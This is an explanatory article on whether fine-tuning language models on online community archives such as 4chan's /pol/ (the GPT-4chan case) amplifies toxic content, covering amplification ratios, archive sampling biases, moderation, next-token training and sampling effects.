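# Whether Fine-Tuning a Language Model on a Subculture's Posts Amplifies Its Most Extreme Content

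## What counts as amplification, and the models that raised the question

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large, general body of writing, and anyone with suitable hardware can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text they choose. When that text is the archive of an online community, the resulting model writes roughly as the community does, including its slang, running jokes, politics and abuse. Hobbyists make such models for fun. Researchers can use them to study how a community talks, or to generate examples for training hate-speech detectors. Proportions matter, especially for research. If one in ten forum posts is abusive but three in ten of the model's posts are, the model has amplified the abuse, and anyone who treats it as a stand-in for the forum will think the forum is more abusive than it is.

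### GPT-4chan

The best-known case dates from June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on about 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts came from an archive that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues released with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). Kilcher, writing as ykilcher, described the model's intended use on its documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, as "to reproduce text according to the distribution of its input data". This implies that each kind of content should be about as common in the model's output as in the posts, which can be tested.

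Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/. The Next Web reported that ten bots wrote over 30,000 posts in some 7,000 threads, and on one day made more than a tenth of all posts on the board. Blank replies helped reveal that they were bots. Real users also post without text, but they usually attach a picture. The model copied the habit of leaving out text but could not attach pictures.

Accounts differ on how closely the model imitated the board. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) quotes Kilcher's verdict that the model "perfectly encapsulated the mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling" and distrust there. In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he described his bots to the reporter as "by far the mildest, most timid content you'll find on 4chan", while the reporter considered the AI "just as vile as the posts it was trained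 on". In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student posting as KCramer, tried the demo with four harmless tweets and found three of the responses "off the rails". She guessed that maybe 20,000 of the 30,000 bot posts were toxic.

So within days the same model had a reputation for being milder than the board, for being equal to it, and for being toxic about two times in three. That last rate would be well above the 37% of /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues found scored over the midpoint of a standard toxicity scale. Nobody had measured the model's actual rate. With three bad answers out of four, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99% at the usual 95% confidence. People who knew the model only from Kilcher's main video had an even worse sample. According to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022), that video featured only the blandest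 output, and the raw material was in a second video.

Kilcher measured the model's performance on standard benchmarks and advertised that it scored better than GPT-J or GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In a 2022 essay for The Gradient, Andrey Kurenkov pointed out that all these models do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning that merely scrambled some of the misconceptions would raise the score. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the model is more abusive than /pol/. Kilcher kept logs of the bots' exchanges and offered them to researchers, and the human posts in the same threads would have made a very good baseline. But no comparison of how abusive the two were appeared in the model's documentation or the public argument over it.

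Some critics did use the word "amplifying". Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, wrote that the bot was amplifying the opinions of 4chan's echo chamber. Ring was concerned with how the extra posts affected readers, and this criticism could hold even if a model exactly matched the board's mix of extreme and milder posts.

People have kept making such models. *GPT4chan Series Release* announced two newer ones, trained mostly on 2023 posts from 4chan boards other than /pol/. The page for *Assistant Pepe 70B*, updated in April 2026, connects that model's benchmark results to speculation about the value of 4chan data.

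### How a model comes to write like a forum

Given some text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in real text. Fine-tuning repeats this process on new text, starting from the weights that general training produced. The model keeps its grammar and much of its knowledge, but its predictions shift toward the new source. Kilcher's fine-tuning run went through the /pol/ archive once.

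To write a post, the software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical tic of language models, stresses that a model cannot retract a token it has produced. If a slur appears early in a post, the model therefore generates the rest as a continuation of text that contains the slur.

Sampling settings often change the probabilities a model has learned. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a temperature above 1 evens the odds. Another setting, top_p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. For GPT-4chan, ykilcher suggested a temperature of 0.8 with a top_p of 0.8. If the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, this temperature changes them to about 65%, 28% and 7%. The top_p setting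 then removes the third word, leaving roughly 70% and 30%. The model was intended to reproduce the distribution of its data, but the suggested settings sample from a somewhat different one. They can make a given post more or less extreme, because a slur becomes more likely if it was the 60% word and is removed if it was the 10% word.

The type of model being fine-tuned also matters. GPT-J is a base model, which EleutherAI trained only to predict text. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests, usually with safety training so that they refuse harmful requests and avoid abuse. The two types behave differently even before fine-tuning on forum posts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared both versions of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The base versions tended to answer hostile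 prompts with hostility, with toxicity probabilities sometimes above 98%. The instruction-tuned versions were toxic much less often, though still some of the time. An instruction-tuned model therefore starts fine-tuning with some resistance to toxicity that GPT-J never had.

### The amplification ratio

To put a number on the question, choose a property that a post either has or lacks, such as scoring above some toxicity threshold. The base rate is the share of the community's real posts that have it. Then:

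amplification ratio = (rate in the model's outputs) ÷ (rate in comparable real posts)

Suppose a researcher sets aside 2,000 posts before fine-tuning, along with their threads, so that the model never trains on them. A classifier marks 240 of the posts, or 12%, as toxic. The researcher then gives the model each thread up to the point where the real post appeared, has it write the next post, and runs the same classifier on the outputs. If 360 are toxic, the rate is 18% and the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's rate matched that of the real posts, and a ratio below 1 would mean attenuation. With only 100 threads, the same percentages would be weak evidence of amplification, because the six-point gap would have a standard error of about five points. With 2,000 threads, the standard error is about one point.

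The ratio should be reported with the base rate. On a board like /pol/, where 37% of posts count as toxic, no model can score above 2.7, because at that ratio every output is toxic. On a forum with a base rate of 1%, only 10% of posts from a model with a ratio of 10 are toxic.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "comparable". Suppose that a quarter of the posts in the example come from heated threads, where 30% are toxic, and the rest from calm threads, where 6% are, so that 12% of all posts are toxic. If a model that copies both kinds of thread perfectly is prompted only with heated threads, 30% of its outputs will be toxic, an apparent ratio of 2.5 against the forum as a whole. If the same model is prompted only with calm threads, the ratio falls to 0.5.

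The toxicity of a real model's output depends on its prompt. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, found that text generated without a prompt was slightly less toxic than the training data. When the prompts came from the web, more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and larger models matched the prompt's toxicity more closely than smaller ones.

The clearest demonstration of how much a mismatch between prompts and training captions can mislead comes from image generation. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance of occupations in its training images. For each of 62 occupations, they took the percentage of women among the generated images, G, and among the training images, T, and computed |G − 50| − |T − 50|, which is positive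 when the generated images are further from an even split. The average was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification. But their prompts gave only the occupation ("A photo of the face of an engineer"), while many training captions also state the person's gender, and do so more often when it is unusual for the job: 68% of the female mechanics had such a caption, against 30% of the male ones. Excluding those captions reduced the average to 8.66. Also selecting the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 4.35, and using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.68. That last test favors a low figure, since a caption containing the word "female" largely determines the gender shown. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05, about a sixth of the original.

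Cramer's tweets had the same problem. There is no record of how /pol/ regulars would have answered them, so there is no baseline for measuring amplification. Matched comparisons are feasible, though. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate particular social media users from samples of their posts, then compared the output with the users' actual replies. About 5% of those replies were toxic, and some of the models produced toxic replies more often than that.

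### Posts, members and readers

Even a ratio of exactly 1 can be misread, because there is more than one correct way to measure how toxic a community is. Suppose a forum's 100 members wrote 1,000 posts, and five of them wrote all 120 of the toxic ones. Then 12% of posts are toxic, but only 5% of members write toxic posts. If the toxic posts are also in busy threads, where each post gets three times the usual number of views, they account for 360 of every 1,240 views, or about 29% of what readers see.

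A model trained on the archive learns from posts, so the 12% is the figure it could match. If it does, someone who reads a hundred of its outputs as if each came from a different member will conclude that twelve of those members are abusive, when the true number is five. Someone who knows the forum from its busiest threads may find the same model oddly tame.

The share of members can't be measured for /pol/. The board's poster IDs link one person's posts only within a single thread, and Papasavva and colleagues found that users had signed under 1% of posts with the code that makes an author recognizable in other threads. The share of views is no easier to recover from an archive of posts. It surely differs from the share of posts, because the site keeps active threads at the top of the board. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes this system,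 in which only a thread's first 300 posts can move it to the top.

### What "extreme" can mean

Two of the replies Cramer got were extreme in different ways. One was a single racial slur, and the other turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Toxicity classifiers mainly target hostile wording, as in the first reply. For example, the Gopher paper uses the definition behind Google's widely used Perspective classifier, which begins "a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment". Rudeness and radical opinions can each appear without the other.

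A community can hold extreme beliefs and still be less toxic than others on the same site. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) examined a forum on the website Voat for followers of QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a "deep state" plot against Donald Trump. On that forum, 23.3% of posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 39.9% in the site's general discussion forums. A model fine-tuned on the QAnon posts could have a toxicity ratio of 1 and still voice the theory far more or less often than the forum's users do.

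Another kind of content is ritual repetition, the formulas that members post largely because other members post them. On /pol/, the word "bump", which users post to push a thread back to the top, is prominent enough to appear among the board's main topics in several years. Slogans and slurs can work in much the same way. If a model overproduces a stock phrase that contains a slur, its toxicity rate rises even if its output is otherwise no more hostile or radical. A single ratio for "extreme content" would not show whether repetition, hostility or radicalism had increased.

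### Where amplification could enter

The archive may be lopsided before training begins, if a few prolific members wrote much of it or moderators deleted part of it. Training on next tokens may or may not preserve the frequencies in the archive. The model may memorize, word for word, texts that users have pasted thousands of times. During generation, sampling settings favor whatever is already likely. Preference tuning, which trains a model toward answers that human raters like, may also shift frequencies. *Artificial Epanorthosis* cites an investigation by Juzek and Ward into why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". They found no evidence that the raw training data or the sampling method was responsible, and their tests were consistent with a role for preference tuning but did not establish one. After the model has generated its output, a classifier that mistakes a community's slang for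 abuse can distort the ratio. If the starting model is instruction-tuned, fine-tuning may also weaken its safety training, in which case some of the abuse in the output reflects that change as well as what the forum's members wrote.

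## Who writes a forum's archive, and what is kept in it

Even before anyone trains a model on it, a forum's archive can be more extreme than the forum's members, or milder than the live forum was. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members and 10,000 posts. Fifty members wrote 6,000 of the posts, and half of those are hostile. The other 950 members wrote the remaining 4,000, of which 5% are hostile. The archive then contains 3,200 hostile posts, or 32% of the total, but the average member's share of hostile posts is only 7.25%. A model that reproduced the archive's mix of posts exactly would write hostile posts 4.4 times as often as the average member.

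### Who posts

Many people who read a site never appear in its archive. According to The Conversation's *Taylor Swift's Eras Tour is a potent reminder*, research from 2019 found that 75% of Twitter users were lurkers, who read without posting. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel wrote in a 2025 Guardian article, quoted by the blog Birchtree, that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019) points out that people who tweet a lot will be overrepresented even in a random sample of tweets.

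The closest real counterpart to the example comes from South Korea. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analyzed 260 million comments by 6.2 million people on the news site Naver News between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote half of the comments, while the least active half wrote 15%. Kim and Noh then ran a classifier on a sample of comments from three groups to separate uncivil comments, which are rude or insulting, from hateful ones, which attack a social group.

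| Commenters, by activity | Uncivil comments | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 44.8% | 15.2% |
| Next 9% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Bottom 40% | 33.2% | 5.8% |

They didn't score the middle half. If between 5.8% and 11.6% of its comments are hateful, then roughly 10% to 12% of all comments are, compared with 6% to 9% for the average commenter. The archive would then overstate the average commenter's hatefulness by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. That is much less than the example's 4.4, mainly because Naver's heaviest commenters are less than three times as hateful as its lightest, whereas the example assumed a tenfold gap.

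Writers often make the evidence from Reddit sound more dramatic than it is. In their literature review *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that social media distorts norms because a small minority of extreme users posts so much. The review reports that 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content, a statistic repeated in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *social media makes you weird* (2024). It is easy to misread this as a third of all content being toxic.

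*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) covers 2.2 billion comments from 18 months of Reddit. It classes an account as abusive if it ever posted a comment scoring above 0.9 for severe toxicity on the Perspective classifier. Abusive accounts made up 3.1% of all accounts and wrote 33.3% of all comments, but fewer than 3% of those comments were toxic. Some of the concentration follows from the definition, since a person who posts 500 comments has many more chances to score above 0.9 once than a person who posts five. The share of accounts classed as abusive also depends on the cutoff. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same data and found that lowering the cutoff to 0.5 raised that share from 3.1% to 33.1%.

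The most toxic accounts wrote little of the toxic content. Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the abusive accounts into three types. "Serial abusers" typically posted only 25 comments, 18% of them toxic, and wrote 3.1% of all toxic comments. "Occasional abusers" typically posted 521 comments, 2.4% of them toxic, and wrote about 71% of all toxic comments. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2021 study by Saveski and colleagues, in which moderately toxic users produced most of the toxic content.

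It is less clear whether people who post more are also more toxic. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, scored 123 million comments by about a million randomly chosen Reddit users. Average toxicity rose with activity, and future heavy posters were already more toxic in their first comments. On Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, the most active users were the least toxic. Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation on Reddit between how much an account posts and how toxic it is (r = 0.01). Group averages can rise even when the correlation across individual accounts is tiny, so the two Reddit results may both be right. But a developer can't assume that a community's heaviest posters are its most hostile ones.

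### What members vote up

Some developers keep only posts that other members liked, which on mainstream forums probably makes the sample milder. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) examines comments in 97 of the most popular subreddits (Reddit's communities) that violated any of eight norms most of these communities share, including those against personal attacks and bigotry. In 2016–17, violating comments had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 7.32, compared with 10.27 for comments overall. In 2020 the gap was wider, at 6.07 against 12.17.

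A community that enjoys hostility might vote differently, but there is little evidence on this. *Reading In-Between the Lines* (2020) examined Dissenter, a service from the social network Gab that lets people comment on any web page. On average, comments were most toxic on pages with net votes near zero and less toxic on pages with strongly positive or negative net votes. However, users voted on the pages rather than the comments, and about 70% of the pages had no votes.

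A dataset of a forum's busiest threads may be harsher than the forum as a whole, even if a dataset of its best-rated comments would be milder. In *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, Shankaran and Sharma (2024) studied the top 100 posts from each of eight subreddits that tolerate profanity, along with the replies, for a total of 1.1 million comments. They found that toxic comments tended to have toxic discussions beneath them. Blumer and Kleinberg found that Reddit links that drew more discussion also drew more toxic discussion, and that on Naver a small group of heavy commenters dominated the most popular stories.

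### What moderators delete

Deletion makes an archive milder than what members posted. On the subreddits Park and colleagues studied, the effect was small. Moderators removed about 5% of violating comments in 2016–17 and 11% in 2020. Of the comments still online, 6.25% were violations in the first period and 4.28% in the second. Adding back the removed violations raises these rates to about 6.5% and 4.8%.

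Moderators remove some kinds of content much more often than others. In 2016–17 they removed 35% of comments with links to pornography but only 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Training data drawn from the remaining comments would contain noticeably fewer links to pornography than members had posted, but nearly all of the slurs.

The loss is much greater when a site closes an entire community. Park and colleagues started from a list of 100 subreddits, but three of them, including r/The_Donald and r/Incels, were no longer on the site. A developer who scraped Reddit at that point would have missed them. Third-party archives can preserve such communities. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026), for example, uses r/incels data from Pushshift, a service that archives Reddit.

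### The /pol/ archive

The archive that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan contains 3.4 million threads from June 29, 2016 to November 1, 2019. 4chan permanently deletes threads within about a week after they become inactive, so Papasavva and colleagues had to copy them before then. Their software checked every five minutes which threads were active and copied each one once it became inactive. The archive is missing anything that 4chan's volunteer moderators, known as janitors, had deleted by then. The software found nothing to copy for about 6% of threads, apparently because janitors had removed the whole thread.

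These missing threads can't have changed the board's toxic share much. Even if they were of average length and every post in them was toxic, counting them would raise the share only from 37% to about 41%. Janitors can also delete single posts from a thread, and nobody knows how many the archive lost that way.

Papasavva and colleagues also scored the posts on six other scales. The share of posts scoring above 0.5 was 36% for inflammatory content, 35% for insults, 33% for profanity, 30% for obscenity, 16% for spam and 27% for severe toxicity, which is less sensitive to friendly swearing. A researcher who scored a model's output for severe toxicity but compared it with the 37% figure would therefore underestimate the model's amplification ratio by more than a quarter.

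People also post more on days of dramatic events, so those days make up a larger share of the archive. /pol/ averaged 112,300 posts a day but had 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US presidential election and 189,000 on March 15, 2019, when a terrorist killed 51 people at mosques in New Zealand. A reformatted copy of the archive on Hugging Face, available only to approved researchers and safety teams, is the preliminary training data for a newer model called Yotsuba.

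### Which boards and posts the developer chooses

The developer of the two newer GPT4chan models left /pol/ out of their training data. The announcement, *GPT4chan Series Release*, praises 4chan for its "coherent replies and nice topics" and suggests analyzing 4chan posts by probing the models' outputs. But Papasavva and colleagues describe /pol/ as a containment board, where 4chan tolerates distasteful content so that it doesn't disturb the other boards. Without /pol/, the models probably make 4chan look milder than it is. GPT-4chan has the reverse problem, because it was trained only on /pol/, one of about 70 boards. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) also collected posts from 4chan's sports and international boards to put /pol/ in context.

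The choice of boards matters a lot on Reddit too. Among the subreddits Park and colleagues studied, the share of comments that broke the shared norms ranged from 0.9% on r/AskHistorians to 14.5% on r/politics. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, estimated that nearly half of Reddit's political talk takes place in subreddits where less than a quarter of the content is political, and that it is less toxic there. Someone who wanted a model of political discussion might choose only boards like r/politics, and would then miss this less toxic talk.

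Selecting posts by keyword can distort a sample far more. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from a single day in 2022 for eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Because random sampling finds so few examples, hate speech researchers usually search for them. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 73 that used keyword searches and 26 that drew on pages or platforms where hate was likely. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a team that found personal attacks in only 0.9% of 37,000 random comments, so they added comments from blocked users.

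The resulting datasets can be almost entirely hateful. *Hate Lingo* (2018) gathered tweets largely through key phrases and hashtags, and its annotators labeled 96% to 98% of the sampled tweets as hate speech. Definitions of hate speech vary between studies, but a model that produced hate speech at the rate found in this sample would do so more than 100 times as often as the Twitter users in *HateDay* did.

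Even routine cleaning can change how much of a dataset is toxic. Kumar and colleagues dropped comments shorter than 15 characters because classifiers handle them badly. The same rule would have removed a reply that was a single slur, like the one Cramer got from GPT-4chan. *Understanding Toxicity Triggers on Reddit in the Context of Singapore* (Chong and Kwak, 2022) excluded replies by bots and moderators. Those replies are presumably mostly polite, so removing them would slightly raise the toxic share. The GPT4chan developer added a minimum message count to v2ray's dataset *4chan*, presumably to exclude threads with few replies. If busy threads on 4chan are more toxic, as they are on Reddit, this made the dataset a little more toxic.

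Some filters select people rather than posts. *The Radicalization Pipeline* kept r/incels users only if they had made at least one post there and had commented at least four times a month in at least five different months. That left 195 people, who had written 519,001 comments across Reddit, or about 2,700 each. The study's comparison group of 293,098 other users averaged two comments each. The filter makes sense for studying committed members, but a model fine-tuned on those comments would imitate fewer than 200 people.

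### Capping posts per author

A developer can reduce the influence of prolific members by keeping at most a fixed number of posts from each person, chosen at random. In the example at the start of this section, the 50 heavy posters wrote 120 posts each and the others wrote about four each. A cap would have these effects:

| Maximum posts per member | Posts left | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,000 | 32% |
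| 50 | 6,500 | 22% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 14% |
| 10 | 4,500 | 10% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 7% |

With a cap of four, everyone counts about equally and the hostile share falls to the average member's rate. This removes 60% of the posts, and may remove some of the community's voice if the heavy posters also use its slang most. A cap has to be low to make much difference. *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) collected up to 1,000 comments per Reddit user, but the final dataset averaged only 24 per user, so the limit can't have affected many people.

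Capping also changes what the model should be compared with. If a developer trains on the archive with a cap of 20, the output of a model that reproduces the capped archive perfectly will be hostile 14% of the time. Its amplification ratio relative to the original posts is 14 ÷ 32, or 0.44, and the apparent attenuation comes entirely from the cap.

Capping the number of comments kept per person can increase the toxic share of an archive. This would happen where the most active people are the least toxic, as on Wikipedia's talk pages. On Reddit, a cap of 25 would cut the typical occasional abuser from 521 comments to 25 but remove nothing from the typical serial abuser, who is toxic far more often.

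On /pol/, a developer couldn't cap each person's posts across the whole archive, because poster IDs don't carry over from one thread to the next. The developer could cap each person's posts within a thread, but someone who posted in a hundred threads would still count as a hundred people.

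## What next-token training does to the frequency of content

Training a model to predict the next token doesn't inherently favor extreme content. If a model learned a forum's archive perfectly, sampling from the model at a temperature of 1 would give an amplification ratio of 1 relative to that archive, for toxicity and every other property. Real models learn imperfectly, and their errors can raise or lower the ratio.

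### The argument for a ratio of 1

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in the training data. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that it gave 1% has a loss of 4.6.

Let p stand for the probabilities of different posts in the forum's data, and q for the probabilities the model gives them. If the token losses are added up within each post, the average loss per post is:

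loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the posts are. Training can't reduce it because it doesn't depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over real posts and equals the extra loss from the model's errors. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every post its true probability. Sampling from that model at a temperature of 1 produces toxic posts at the same rate as the forum.

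The table shows this for a forum where 12% of posts are toxic, counting only the part of the loss from predicting whether a post is toxic.

| Toxic share of the model's posts | Amplification ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 | 0.392 |
| 12% | 1 | 0.367 |
| 18% | 1.5 | 0.380 |
| 24% | 2 | 0.413 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. Getting the overall rate of one kind of post right is much easier. If a model writes toxic posts 18% of the time when they make up 12% of its training data, multiplying the probability of every toxic post by two thirds and raising the others to compensate lowers the loss, even if the model doesn't write any better. Kalai and colleagues argue similarly that a well-trained base model should be roughly calibrated, meaning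 that the texts it gives high probability have about the right total probability.

However, the loss is not very sensitive to such errors. In the table, correcting a ratio of 1.5 lowers the loss by about 0.013 per post. If the loss averages 3.5 per token, which is realistic for a small model, a 30-token post has a total loss of 105. Amplification by half therefore raises the total by only about 0.01%, and a developer who monitors only the loss won't notice it.

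The argument also depends on the loss rewarding correct frequencies, not just plausible posts. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, point out that a generator trained on pictures of many animals could produce only new pictures of cats, and all of its output would still be valid. Their stricter standard requires each group's share of the output to be close to its share of the data. This is nearly the same as requiring a ratio of 1 for each group, but their definition counts only distinct examples. A slogan posted a thousand times would count once, so the two standards could differ a lot on a repetitive forum.

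### Stopping partway

If the training data is limited or the developer stops early, the fine-tuned model ends up somewhere between its original distribution and the forum's. Suppose a base model responds to a forum's threads with toxic posts 4% of the time, and the forum's rate is 12%. If training takes the model halfway, its rate is 8%, or 0.67 times the forum's. If the starting model is more toxic than the forum, its rate after partial training will be higher than the forum's. For example, a model tuned on /pol/ and then briefly on a gardening forum would probably amplify the gardeners' rare abuse.

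In at least one experiment, a fine-tuned model produced toxic text less often than it appeared in the training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model on 20,000 sentences from the web, training it to generate the second half of each sentence from the first. A classifier marked 23% of the data as toxic but only 14.5% of the model's completions, a ratio of 0.63. Incomplete learning may explain part of the gap, and Taori and Hashimoto expected models trained on more data to come closer to 23%. But they also sampled with a top_p of 0.9, which removes unlikely tokens, so the ratio doesn't separate the effect of training from that of sampling.

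### Rare posts

Nobody knows the true probability of a post on a real forum, so it is hard to check a model's estimate. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained one model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that output and compared the probabilities those models gave to 500,000 other sentences with the first model's.

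The new models gave most of the sentences too little probability, and underestimated the rarest ones most. Any imperfect model will underestimate real text on average, because the error in log probability, averaged over text from the true distribution, is the negative of the KL term. LeBrun and colleagues found that the models overestimated garbled sentences, which the researchers made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. The missing probability didn't go to common sentences. Models that had general training before learning the artificial language also underestimated rare sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced this underestimation but didn't eliminate it.

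The experiment didn't measure toxicity, and a common kind of content can consist of texts that are each improbable. More than a third of posts on /pol/ are toxic, but a long, original rant is a very improbable sequence of words, while a two-word insult may be quite probable. The effect on the amplification ratio therefore depends on the form a community's extreme content takes.

Suppose 10% of a forum's posts are original rants. If a model gives the rants 60% of their true probability and other posts 80%, with the remainder going to garbled text, rants make up 6% of its output, or 0.6 times their base rate. Now suppose the extreme 10% are short stock phrases, which keep 90% of their probability while other posts keep 70%. The phrases make up 9% of all output, or 0.9 times their base rate. If a researcher discards the 28% of output that is garbled, the phrases make up 12.5% of the rest, or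 1.25 times their base rate.

### Repeated passes over the archive

Kilcher made a single pass through his archive, but a developer with a smaller one may train on the same posts many times, until the model fits those posts much better than the forum in general. In the artificial-language experiment, one model's probabilities for its training sentences were nearly perfect after about five passes, while it still underestimated the probabilities of sentences it hadn't seen.

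This kind of overfitting doesn't necessarily change how often each type of content appears. In the extreme case, a model that reproduced its training posts at random would have the same toxic share as the training set. Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted GPT-2 by making five times as many passes as before. Its average loss on the training data fell from 3.5 to 0.4, while its perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, about equivalent to choosing among 599 equally likely tokens. The overfitted model also copied more. With the same generation method, 25% of the five-token sequences in its output appeared in its training data, compared with 11% for the normally trained model.

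An overfitted model also reproduces sampling error. If 12% of a forum's posts are toxic, a random sample of 500 could be 9% or 15% toxic. A model that matched the sample perfectly would then produce toxic posts at 0.75 or 1.25 times the forum's rate.

### Errors that build up during generation

During training, the model predicts each next token in text that a person wrote. When it generates a post, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the effect in base models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts. A model's loss per token stayed about the same or fell slightly over a passage of human text, but its uncertainty about each next token kept growing as it generated its own text.

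They propose that the model eventually samples a token it saw very few times in training, and that the unfamiliar context makes its next predictions worse. Larger models had nearly as much trouble with ordinary text as smaller ones. Reducing the error by a factor of ten would take about ten billion times as much data at the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider typical.

So even when the probabilities for single tokens are very good, sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee that long outputs have the right mix of content. This probably matters less for a 30-token forum reply than for an entire thread. The standard remedy is to cut off unlikely tokens during sampling, but this also changes how often different kinds of content appear.

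### Long posts supply more tokens

Suppose 10% of a forum's posts are 300-token rants and the rest have 30 tokens each. In every ten posts, the rant has 300 tokens and the other nine have 270 in total, so rants supply 53% of the training tokens. A model that accurately learned the forum's distribution of posts would still write rants in only about 10% of its posts.

The length of rants shouldn't make the model produce them more often than they appear in the training data, because the loss for a post is the sum of its token losses, which equals the negative logarithm of the whole post's probability. The loss is still lowest when the model gives each post its true probability, however long the post is. Whether the model produces a rant or a short reply depends on its predictions at the points where the two diverge, such as the opening words or the place where a short reply would end. Each post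 has only one opening. In a 300-token rant, the other 290 or so tokens train the model on how a rant continues once it has started.

Token counts do affect what the model learns first. More than half of the training signal comes from rants, so a model with limited capacity or training time may become good at writing them while its short replies are still poor. Its rants could then sound more authentic than its other posts even if it writes them only 10% of the time.

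Other ways of averaging the loss can change the frequency of rants that minimizes it. If a developer averages the loss within each post before averaging across posts, each token of a rant counts a tenth as much as a token of a short reply. The loss is then lowest when the model writes rants 1.1% of the time, so a perfect learner would have an amplification ratio of 0.11 for rants.

The measured ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. If a researcher has a perfect model write a long run of posts and cuts the text into 30-token pieces, about 53% of the pieces will come from rants. Only 10% of real posts are rants, so comparing the two figures would give an apparent ratio of 5.3.

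### What classifiers show about bias amplification

The best-known early evidence that models amplify patterns in their data comes from classifiers, which assign labels instead of generating text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label what is happening in a photo. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the model exaggerated gender imbalances by an average of 5 percentage points.

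*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) examined when models exaggerate correlations in their training data. The researchers inverted some of the images in a dataset so that inversion was correlated with the correct label but didn't determine it. Models usually exaggerated the correlation, most strongly early in training, apparently because inversion was easier to recognize than the object in the picture. When the label was instead easier to recognize than the feature correlated with it, early training weakened the correlation. Amplification also increased when models were too small or very large, and it fell when there was plenty of training data.

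Both studies counted only the label the model ranked highest, and this alone can cause amplification. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of female healthcare workers, where two thirds are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the images tells them apart. A classifier that estimates the probabilities perfectly will still label every photo "nurse", because that is the more likely label. If it instead drew each label at random according to those probabilities, about two thirds of the labels would be "nurse", as in the data.

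Language models usually generate text by sampling. In a thread where 30% of real replies are hostile, a perfect model sampled at a temperature of 1 writes a hostile reply 30% of the time. If it always chose the more likely of "hostile" and "not hostile", it would never write a hostile reply in that thread, and it would always write one in a thread where the rate is 60%. The classifier results are therefore poor evidence that sampled text amplifies a forum's abuse.

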